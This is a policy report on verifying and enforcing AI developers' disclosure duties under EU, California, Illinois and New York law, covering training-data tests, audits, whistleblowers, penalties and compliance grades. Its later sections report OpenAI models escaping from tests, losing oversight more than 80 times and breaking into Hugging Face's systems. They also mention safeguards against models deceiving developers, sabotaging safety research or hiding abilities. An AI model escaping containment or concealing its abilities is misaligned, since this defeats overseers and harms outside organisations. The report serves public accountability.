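Repetition makes detection easier. The test detected about 79% of scientific papers that the model had been trained on eight times, although this figure comes from only about 100 pairs. So this test, too, works best for famous books.

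Testing a whole collection also works much better than testing one document. With the nearly perfect reference, 13 pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that a collection had been in the training data. With an earlier public version of the model as the reference, the same chance required 87 pairs. A publisher with a large catalogue could use such a test, but it would need similar texts that the developer certainly did not have, such as unpublished manuscripts by the same authors. A poor match can produce false positives. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unused scientific papers with unused forum posts, the test wrongly concluded in more than 99.9% of trials that the papers had been in the training data, because training on other papers had made all scientific papers easier for the model to predict.

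These figures come from one small model and may not hold for a large commercial one. The tests also require the model's exact token probabilities, which many companies do not provide.

Even a perfect membership test could not show that a developer's list of datasets is complete, because the tester has to think of a document before testing for it. If a developer names ten datasets and leaves out an eleventh, the tester will find the omission only by guessing what was in it. Negative results also prove little when the test misses most of the documents the developer used. No test of the model can reveal where the developer got a copy of a document, whether it had a licence, or whether it kept pirated books that it never trained on.

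Authors can prepare better evidence by planting a canary, a unique piece of text that appears nowhere else. Suppose a publisher generates 1,000 random strings of letters and draws one by lot to hide in its online edition. If a later model finds that string more predictable than any of the other 999, the chance of this happening by coincidence is 1 in 1,000. The unused strings provide a fair comparison. Shen and colleagues point out that a canary has to survive attempts to remove it and still leave a detectable trace. Canaries also don't help authors whose books the developer copied years ago.

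### Proofs of training data

Cryptography might eventually provide what membership inference can't, which is evidence that a developer used nothing beyond the data it declared.

The simplest tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one comma in the file changes the hash, but nobody can work out the file's contents from the hash. A developer could publish the hash of its training dataset before training begins. An inspector who later examined the dataset could recompute the hash to check whether the developer had altered the data since.

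The developer would still have to show that it trained the model on that dataset and no other. It could use a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a checker confirm that a claim is true without seeing the data behind it. Shen and colleagues describe research towards proofs that every step of training used only the data in the original fingerprint. If an inspector searched the dataset for the novelist's book and found nothing, such a proof would rule out the possibility that the developer had also trained on a second, hidden dataset.

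Proving every step of training takes a lot of extra computation. *ZKPROV* (2025) avoids this by proving a link between a finished model and an authorised dataset. It is meant for fields such as health care, where a hospital might want to know that a model learned from approved patient records without seeing the records. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, which is a smaller task than proving how a developer trained a frontier model from scratch. Developers could also train inside secure hardware that certifies which program and data it loaded.

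All these methods depend on exact copies. A translated or reworded novel has a different fingerprint from the original, so a simple search would miss the book even though the proof was valid. A proof also doesn't show that the developer obtained the data legally.

A law could already require developers to file a hash of their training data with the regulator before each training run and to keep the data for a set period. Calculating a hash takes very little compute compared with training. These requirements would not prove what the model learned from, but they would make it harder for developers to alter the dataset before an inspection.

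### Letting the regulator look

*Article 91* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep, along with any other information it needs to assess whether they comply. Each request must state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Developers may answer through their lawyers but remain responsible for what the lawyers send.

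Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when the documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel that advises it. The AI Office must first consult the board of national representatives that helps oversee the Act. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

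Officials could use these powers to check a developer's list of websites against its crawler's logs. If they doubted the results of a test in which volunteers tried to plan a virus, they could ask for each volunteer's score and then have biologists run their own tests on the model. These powers are a large advantage over the American laws. Illinois's SB 315, for example, gives officials no comparable right to test a model, although the attorney general can seek evidence in a lawsuit.

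The powers still depend on officials knowing what to ask for. A company that has left a dataset out of its summary is unlikely to mention it in reply to a general question.

### What an auditor tests

Auditors can examine a company's secret records and publish their conclusions without revealing the records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and products, and argues that meaningful assurance requires independent access to non-public information. When assessors do get such access, developers can strongly influence what they examine, when they examine it, and what they publish.

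Voluntary promises vary widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to annual external audits of its compliance with its framework. Anthropic had committed to roughly annual reviews, but only of whether it followed its procedures. Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had made no firm commitment to independent audits.

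Illinois's SB 315 will require each large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028, according to the text published by the Illinois General Assembly. A company that crosses the threshold later has 90 days to do so. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal risk. The report must also describe any material departures, explain the auditor's methods and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have the authority they need.

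An auditor could investigate the developer that promised not to release its model until safeguards blocked 99% of dangerous requests, and then released it at 96%. The auditor could read the original test records, recount the results, and find out who saw the 96% figure and who approved the release.

The audit would not show whether 99% was a sensible standard. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, wants outside evaluators to judge both the risks and whether a model is ready for release (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

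### Who pays the auditor

The developer pays the auditor. Under SB 315, the fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year, so an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The state could instead assign auditors and bill developers. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering the act, so it has a way to collect the money.

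The developer can also require auditors to read documents on its premises and can limit the notes and copies they take. These limits protect secrets but make the auditor's work harder to recheck. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also receive the redacted copy, and the act appears to let the developer keep its permitted redactions even when officials ask for access to the report. Legislators who want officials to judge the redactions should give officials access to the full report.

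California has started by regulating the auditors instead of the developers. From 2029, the law reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) will require anyone who sells or conducts audits of AI companies' compliance with state law to register. Auditors may not assess their own work or have a relationship with the client that would be expected to impair their independence. They also may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, had a major role at the client in the matter under audit. Their reports must describe what they could not examine, which would help keep readers from taking a clean report as proof that the auditor saw everything. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

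The legislature weakened one safeguard before passing the law. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could join the company the week after the audit ends.

A companion law, SB 813, requires the state to set criteria by 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The law expressly does not require developers to hire one (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Earlier versions would have given developers of certified models an advantage in injury lawsuits, and one would have presumed that they had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it. Developers therefore have less reason to volunteer for an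 audit, but a lenient auditor also cannot sell them protection from these lawsuits. MLex (2026) describes the two laws as a first step towards infrastructure for future audit requirements, and Mondaq reports that Connecticut and Virginia have similar laws.

### Auditing without agreed standards

New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement like the one in Illinois, but it was dropped during negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Steptoe notes that early proposals for California's SB 53 also included audits.

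The main objection is that there is no agreed standard for a good audit of an AI developer. TechNet, a group of technology executives, told Illinois legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but *Frontier AI Auditing* says the standards for working with outside assessors are still at an early stage.

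The NYU Stern Center replies that the 2028 start date leaves time to develop methods, and that the law will encourage people to do so. It also points out that the audit is modest, because the auditor only checks whether the company followed its own framework.

The reply is convincing where the framework is specific. An auditor can see that 96% is less than 99% without a national standard. The reply is much weaker where a company promises only that it "may" consult outside experts, since no conduct could break that promise. The NYU Stern Center accepts that nobody can meaningfully audit such commitments, and suggests that the Illinois agency publish guidance on what an adequate audit involves. TechNet's objection therefore supports writing better standards and requiring more exact frameworks, but it doesn't justify leaving the exact promises unchecked in the meantime.

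### Protecting employees who speak up

Regulators and auditors may not know what to ask. An engineer who saw her company leave a failed test out of a report knows what they should ask about, but she may lose her job for telling anyone.

California's SB 53 protects certain employees who reasonably believe they have information about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. The company must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and share those reports with its directors and officers at least every quarter. According to Steptoe, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and once she has made an initial case, the company has to disprove it.

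Illinois protects employees who report such a danger or a violation of the act to the state, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power to act. Large developers must also give anonymous reporters monthly updates on the investigation, and must leave any complaint about a director or officer out of the quarterly reports that person receives. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's frontier law has no whistleblower provisions.

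The Illinois act covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That would include the scientist who ran the virus test, but probably not the engineer who downloaded a library of pirated books or the support worker who reads complaints about a medical chatbot. General whistleblower laws may protect those two. Journalists also aren't among the recipients the act lists, so it doesn't protect an employee who goes to the press because the state has ignored her report.

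The EU covers more subjects. In November 2025, the AI Office opened an online tool where people who work with or for a developer can confidentially report suspected breaches of the AI Act, anonymously if they wish. Since 2 August 2026, EU whistleblower law has also protected people from retaliation for reporting such breaches. A false training-data summary breaches the Act, so the engineer in the pirated-books example could use the tool. Officials would also know from her report which records to request under Article 91.

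Employees can report only what someone at the company has noticed. At first, OpenAI did not know that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, so no whistleblower could have told the state. Some employees may also be mistaken or have a grudge, so officials or auditors usually still have to find records that confirm a report.

The table compares the methods on statements that a developer might make.

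| Context | Developer's statement | Technical tests | Regulator with access | Outside auditor | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | "We did not train on this book" | Can sometimes disprove it; proofs of training data could help confirm it | Can confirm it if the developer kept the data, but the AI Office does not check individual works | Can confirm it from the same data, if a law requires such an audit | Can expose a false denial |
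| Copyright | "Our list of datasets is complete" | Membership inference cannot confirm it; proofs of training data might | Can compare it with download and training logs | Can make the same comparison | Can name a missing dataset |
| Product safety | "The model answers 98% of these questions correctly" | Anyone with access to the model can confirm it | Can confirm it | Can confirm it | Can reveal that the company chose easy questions |
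| Product safety | "We have disclosed every serious failure we know of" | Can find failures, but not whether the developer knew of them | Can check complaints and internal tests | Can check the same records | Can report a failure that the company hid |
| Catastrophic risk | "We followed our safety framework" | Cannot confirm it | Can confirm it from records if the promises are specific | Can confirm it on the same condition | Can report a breach |
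| Catastrophic risk | "The model is very unlikely to contribute to a mass killing" | Can test the model's abilities, but cannot confirm the forecast | Can judge whether the evidence supports it | Can judge the evidence, but Illinois does not require this | Can reveal evidence that the company left out |

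## Enforcing the duty and measuring compliance

When an auditor or whistleblower shows that a disclosure is false, little changes unless someone can penalize the developer or make it correct the disclosure. Shen and colleagues use the term "enforcement gap" for the distance between what companies must disclose and the means of ensuring they disclose it accurately. The gap has been wide so far. The EU's training-data duty applied for a year before the European Commission could enforce it, and California passed its training-data law, AB 2013, without naming an enforcer.

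### Who can act, and for how much

The EU sets the largest fine. Developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. A start-up with turnover of €100 million could therefore lose 15% of it, while a large developer could lose at most 3%.

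AB 2013 has no enforcement clause, so LawAI expects the state to rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, probably at the attorney general's discretion. That law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 for each violation. Private individuals can sue only if they lost money or property because of the practice, and they can get a court order or their money back, but not damages. A novelist, for example, would struggle to show that she lost money or property because a developer didn't publish a training-data summary.

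Under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation depending on severity. They apply to large frontier developers that fail to publish or send a required document, fail to report an incident, make false statements about their compliance or break their own safety frameworks. New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

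| Law | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Who else can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | European Commission, through the AI Office | Higher of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Businesses that build on a model can file a complaint |
| California AB 2013 | None named; probably the attorney general and other public prosecutors | $2,500 per violation | People who lost money or property |
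| California SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | Employees, over retaliation |
| New York RAISE Act | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No private right to sue |

Published accounts differ on the maximum penalty under Illinois's SB 315, so the act itself is the best source for the figure. The duties in the Illinois and New York laws start in 2027 at the earliest, so neither state has a compliance record yet.

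The right to complain in the EU is useful mainly for product safety. According to Mondaq, a business that builds on a model can complain to the AI Office that the developer has broken the rules, for example by withholding technical information. The small company with the medical chatbot could do this if the model's developer never told it whether the acceptable-use policy allows medical advice. A complaint doesn't entitle the company to compensation, but it can give the AI Office the facts it needs to open an inquiry.

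### The sums for one developer

Take a large developer with $10 billion in annual revenue. In the EU, its maximum fine is 3% of that, or $300 million.

The penalty under AB 2013 depends on how a court counts violations. If one missing summary is one violation, the penalty is $2,500. If a developer omits all twelve required items for each of five systems, and each omission is a violation, the penalty is 60 × $2,500 = $150,000. A prosecutor could also try to count each Californian who used the product as a separate violation. With 10 million users, the theoretical maximum would be $25 billion, though a court would be very unlikely to impose anything like that for an incomplete web page. Because the Unfair Competition Law leaves the counting to judges, the penalty is hard to estimate and plan for.

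The maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which this developer earns in about 53 minutes. If it broke its framework, published a misleading report about it and then failed to report an incident, California could seek up to $3 million. New York could seek up to $7 million for similar conduct ($1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the others), if a court treated the second and third as later violations even when the state brought all three together.

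These amounts are small compared with what a developer can earn from a breach. The developer in the virus example promised to wait until its safeguards blocked 99% of dangerous requests. If reaching that standard takes two more months, and the new model would bring in $100 million a month, releasing it early would bring in an extra $200 million, against a penalty of $1 million. A company that still keeps its promise does so for other reasons, such as its reputation, its staff's views or fear of a catastrophe. Legislators who want the penalty itself to deter breaches would have to tie it to revenue, as the EU does, or to the profit from the breach.

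### When silence is cheaper

A developer that used pirated books also has to consider what an honest summary would cost it. US copyright law allows a court to award between $750 and $30,000 for each registered work, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. Anthropic's settlement in the Bartz case covered about 480,000 works. For that number:

- the minimum award is 480,000 × $750 = $360 million
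- the settlement, at about $3,000 per work, was $1.5 billion
- the maximum for wilful copying is 480,000 × $150,000 = $72 billion

Even the minimum award is more than the $300 million fine.

Suppose the developer expects to pay $1.5 billion if authors win, and that naming the pirate library in its summary would raise their chance of winning from 20% to 60%. Naming the library then costs the developer an average of 0.4 × $1.5 billion = $600 million. If the chance of the maximum fine of $300 million is one in ten, leaving the library out costs an average of $30 million. Even a certain fine would cost less than disclosure. If the regulator caught half of all such omissions, the fine would have to reach $1.2 billion, or 12% of revenue, to match the expected cost of disclosure.

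Disclosure is much less risky for a developer that bought or licensed its books. Judge Alsup held that training on purchased copies was fair use, so a summary that shows only such copies gives authors less to sue over, although other courts may disagree with him. Concealing sources is also risky, because authors who later obtain the records in a lawsuit could use a misleading summary to help show that the copying was wilful, which raises the maximum award per work fivefold.

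Besides fining a developer, the European Commission can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If a fifth of the developer's revenue comes from Europe, withdrawing all its models there for two months would cost it about $333 million, and it would still have to provide the summary afterwards. But officials are unlikely to take a product away from millions of users over a missing list of websites, and developers know this.

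A presumption that the developer used the work, like the one in the French bill, addresses the incentive to hide sources more directly than a bigger fine would, because staying silent no longer reduces the developer's chance of having to pay.

### A year of duties without powers

The EU's duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. During that year, the AI Office received information from developers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which it describes as its first tool of choice. It planned to continue these dialogues after its enforcement powers began and to use those powers only where dialogue was not enough.

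OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty started. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from a group that campaigns for open access to knowledge, found that none of GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series models had come with a meaningful summary. Each had a few lines in its technical documents. For GPT-5, this was one sentence that mentioned public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. All three companies had signed the code of practice that repeats the duty.

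Open Future suggests two explanations. The companies may have been waiting for someone else to publish first, since they faced no penalty for delay before August 2026. They may also have been reluctant to confirm that they all trained on more or less everything publicly available, in which case their lists of the largest websites would be nearly identical. The second explanation would mean that the summaries contain few trade secrets, but it remains a guess because the companies had not published the lists needed to test it.

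Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the evaluation unit does not do all the supervision. The Commission has also been hiring, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Still, its officials have to question companies with far larger legal and technical departments.

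### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers. Mondaq dates them 29 August, which cannot be right, because two journalists reported the requests on 26 August. In *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, one of those journalists, Borak (2026), counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia.

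Under the requests, some of the most advanced developers had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in an interview for *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (Henning, 2026) that the copyright questions went to developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions.

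A company that ignores a request risks a fine, though Henning reports that the Commission would first send a second request. A misleading answer can also lead to a fine. Unlike during the dialogues, a company can now break the law by answering badly, even if nobody has yet proved that its summary is false.

On 1 September, Virkkunen wrote that the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that by early November the companies had answered and the AI Office was analysing their replies. On 6 November, the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their models had escaped from tests.

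According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), Virkkunen confirmed that both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the law requires. But she said the reports had not given officials an overall picture, partly because the companies sometimes did not know what their own models were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission therefore wants to know how many incidents there were, which ones affected Europe, what the companies have changed since, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

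As of late November, the Commission was still requesting information from developers. Pour Demain and two other organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to go beyond information requests to evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check what developers declare, such as how much computing power they used. Three months is a short time to read the answers of more than 30 companies, so the absence of fines does not yet show that the Commission is unwilling to impose them. Until it does, though, developers have no example of what happens to a company with a poor summary.

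### Grading the summaries

The best public evidence on compliance comes from the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin. Its researchers look for the summaries, compare them with the Act and the Commission's explanatory notice, and give each one two grades between A+ and F. Roughly, the transparency grade reflects whether the summary contains the required information, and the usefulness grade reflects whether a rightsholder or other reader could use it.

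In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) described the first results. Of the five summaries reviewed, only the one for Microsoft's Phi model failed. Small open-source teams had written most of the others, which suggests the form is not too difficult to complete. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries.

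The numbers then rose quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Summaries | Models apparently missing one |
|---|---|---|
| March | 5 reviewed | Not counted |
| 7 August | 39 found, 38 graded | 20 |
| Early December | 80 found, 64 graded | 46 |

The August figures come from the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and the latest ones from its regularly updated page, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. In August, most summaries got a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The December grades differ sharply by type of developer:

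| Developers | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small developers of open models and public bodies (Pleias, Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France, Hugging Face, SpeakLeash, Poland's digital ministry) | 9 | B+ to A+ | C+ to A+ |
| Image companies that emphasise licensed data (Bria AI, Adobe) | 3 | C+ to B+ | B+ to A+ |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI | 21 | C to C+ | D+ to C |
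| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C |
| Chinese companies (MiniMax, Tencent, ByteDance, DeepSeek) | 7 | D+ to C+ | D to C |

The other 11 summaries come from various companies. One, by the German developer Aleph Alpha, got an A+ for transparency, so a commercial developer can complete the form properly. It got only a C+ for usefulness, perhaps partly because the form does not ask for the facts an individual author needs.

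The pattern fits the developers' incentives. Groups that train on open data, and image companies that advertise their licences, have little to lose from naming their sources and may gain customers. Developers that collect most of what they can find online have more to lose, and their summaries are vaguer. But small teams also tend to have fewer models and simpler datasets, so their better grades don't necessarily mean that the larger companies are hiding something.

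### What was wrong with them

The August assessment describes defects that made the summaries much less useful than you would expect from the template. The most serious for copyright was that no developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the template calls for the largest 10% of domains, so the novelist whose book somebody uploaded to a file-sharing site would have had no list to search.

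Most developers said they had used Common Crawl but did not say which version. Each version contains different pages, so the novelist would also not know which version's index to search. Some developers, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, so website owners could not easily block them.

The wording was often evasive. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it used them for the model in question. Google covered whole families of models with one document, even where the models differed significantly. By contrast, Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models in the same family, and these showed important differences.

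Many of the summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with the model's other documents, and the researchers found several others almost by accident. The law depends on people such as novelists reading these summaries, so it achieves little if even trained researchers need luck to find them.

Selective publication was another problem. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but by December had still not published one for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face. A summary for one model can legally cover a closely related one, so the omission may be lawful, but readers cannot tell from the documents whether it is.

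The grades are judgements by researchers who favour more disclosure, and they carry no legal weight. The defects are easier to check than the grades, because anyone can open a summary and see whether it contains a list of domains. Regulators could reasonably start with that check.

### How much enforcement explains

The timing suggests that enforcement mattered. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries by March, seven months after the duty began, but all three had published them by December. Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large 3, which belong to model families that Open Future had criticised in 2025, now have summaries too. Both models were already on the market, so new releases cannot explain their summaries.

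The Chinese companies provide a second clue. On 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab found a summary from only one of them, MiniMax. By December it had also found summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. The Commission had sent its requests between those dates, some of them to companies in Asia, but it has not named the recipients.

But the totals exaggerate the change. The March figure counts the summaries that the researchers reviewed, while the later figures count all those they found, and the researchers got better at searching. Developers also released many new models during the year. Microsoft published 20 of the 80 summaries counted in December, including some for Phi-1, Phi-2 and other models from 2023 and 2024, which don't need summaries until August 2027. These early summaries are welcome, but they reflect one company's decision to cover its older models more than they reflect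 compliance across the industry.

The share of models with a summary did not rise after August. In August the researchers had found summaries for 39 of the 59 models that apparently needed one (66%), and in December for 80 of 126 (63%). Neither percentage is exact, because the lists of missing models are preliminary, one summary can cover several models, and the December total includes the older Microsoft models. Google accounts for 14 of the 46 missing summaries, but its family-wide documents may be meant to cover some of those models. The list also contains no models from Alibaba or Moonshot, so 46 could instead be too low.

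The number of summaries increased more than their quality did. The large American developers were still getting Cs and Ds in December, after four months of enforcement. This would make sense if companies were more afraid of being fined for publishing nothing than for publishing something vague. An official can easily prove that a summary is missing, but has to argue about what "sufficiently detailed" means to show that one is too vague. If the Commission wants better summaries, it will probably have to reject one publicly and explain why.

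Other pressures may have contributed to the rise, including the informal dialogues, press coverage and the researchers' own grades. All similar developers faced the deadline, so there is no comparison group. Enforcement probably explains why the largest developers published when they did, but there is little evidence so far that it made them disclose more.

### California's training-data law in practice

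OpenAI and Anthropic responded to AB 2013 with general summaries, while xAI sued. The lawsuit has not so far stopped the state from enforcing the law, but LawAI found that the attorney general had not started any enforcement or issued guidance on how detailed a summary must be.

This makes compliance hard even to measure. In Europe, a researcher can compare a summary with the official form and note which boxes are empty, but California has no such form. A developer could argue that GPT-5's single sentence about its training data answers the first of the twelve items, since it gives some indication of the sources. No court or official has decided whether it does.

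The attorney general has reasons to wait. If the state demanded more detail now, xAI could use the demand to argue that the law takes its trade secrets. A $2,500 penalty would also hardly justify the cost of a lawsuit. The state could instead publish a sample summary and say that it will treat anything less detailed as a violation, which would cost little and give developers a standard. Until then, the state treats a developer that describes every dataset the same as one that posts a paragraph.

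### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 was that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments. In February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused the company of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required.

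The safeguards at issue are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them for any model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when high risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

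One critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, responded that he did not think the wording was ambiguous. Another, The Midas Project, added that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier and weaker model had already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. OpenAI accepts that it has no definitive test for this ability and relies on substitutes.

A court could therefore decide the legal part of the dispute from the text of the framework. On the factual part, it would have to judge whether substitute tests were good enough, which is much harder and depends on evidence held by the company. OpenAI could also invoke SB 53's defence for reasonable statements made in good faith.

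The clarification is the most troubling part for anyone relying on published frameworks. If a developer can explain what a promise means in the same document that announces the release, outsiders cannot object beforehand. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

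In this case, publication also worked roughly as legislators hoped. An outside group compared a published promise with a published report, noticed an apparent mismatch and got a public explanation within days. But the group cannot sue, and the attorney general's office has not publicly accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 over this model. The office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny any investigation, so the public cannot tell whether it examined the complaint and found it weak, or never examined it.

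### The state turns to a general law

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and, on 30 September, served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information and had already strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organisations and published its findings, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

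The California Attorney General's Office sued on 16 November. The title page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law on public nuisance, which covers interference with a community's shared rights. It does not cite SB 53, although an unfair-competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute.

California accuses OpenAI of falsely telling the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, and of breaking its own internal policies. It also alleges that the company missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its models had already escaped. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and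 that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since July. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Voluntary disclosure can leave out many incidents. According to the state's figures, reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its models more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, about a third. Some of the others may have been trivial, and SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident probably did not require OpenAI to report most of them.

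California says OpenAI has not told it everything, even under subpoena. It describes the company's answers as public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively.

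The penalties may be modest. The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted each customer misled by the company's statements as a violation. The state is also asking for any profits from the alleged violations and for orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, and these could cost the company much more than the penalties.

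General consumer-protection laws have also become the main way to enforce product safety. At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms children and gives dangerous medical advice, among other things. Such laws do not depend on a list of required disclosures or a definition of an incident, so they can cover conduct that legislators did not foresee. But the state generally uses them after the harm, and must prove in each case that a statement misled people or that a practice was unfair. A specific disclosure duty makes this easier to prove, because the developer has to put its safety claims in writing before anyone is hurt, and prosecutors can compare those claims with what it did.

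## Estimating and limiting the cost of compliance

Disclosure laws cost developers money in three ways. A developer has to prepare the information, which may mean running tests as well as writing up records. Publishing it exposes the developer to lawsuits and helps competitors. And if several authorities want the same facts, the developer has to repeat some of the work for each.

### Which cost matters most

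For copyright disclosures, the largest cost is usually exposure to lawsuits. A program can extract a list of websites from a crawler's logs, but naming a pirate library might add hundreds of millions of dollars to the damages a developer can expect to pay.

Much of that is not a cost to society, because a developer that copied illegally is paying authors what it already owed them. Disclosure also saves authors money. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that poor information makes it more expensive for them to gather evidence or seek a licence. It cites a survey of artists in which 22% had found that developers used their work for training and 63% were unsure. An estimate that counts the developer's legal exposure should count these savings too. But a developer that did nothing illegal may still have to defend itself in court, or have a rival copy its choice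 of sources.

Most of the spending on product safety goes to testing. Suppose pharmacists check a medical chatbot's answers to 2,000 questions, at five minutes per answer and $80 an hour. One round takes about 167 hours and costs about $13,300, so four rounds a year, one after each update of the underlying model, cost about $53,000. A company that sells to hospitals would need many of these tests anyway, so only the extra ones count as a cost of the law.

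For catastrophic risk, too, writing a safety framework costs little compared with running the experiments behind it. The American laws let the developer choose its tests, so the cost depends largely on what it has promised to do. Redaction and confidential filing limit what the developer must reveal publicly, but it has to send similar documents to several authorities.

### Published estimates

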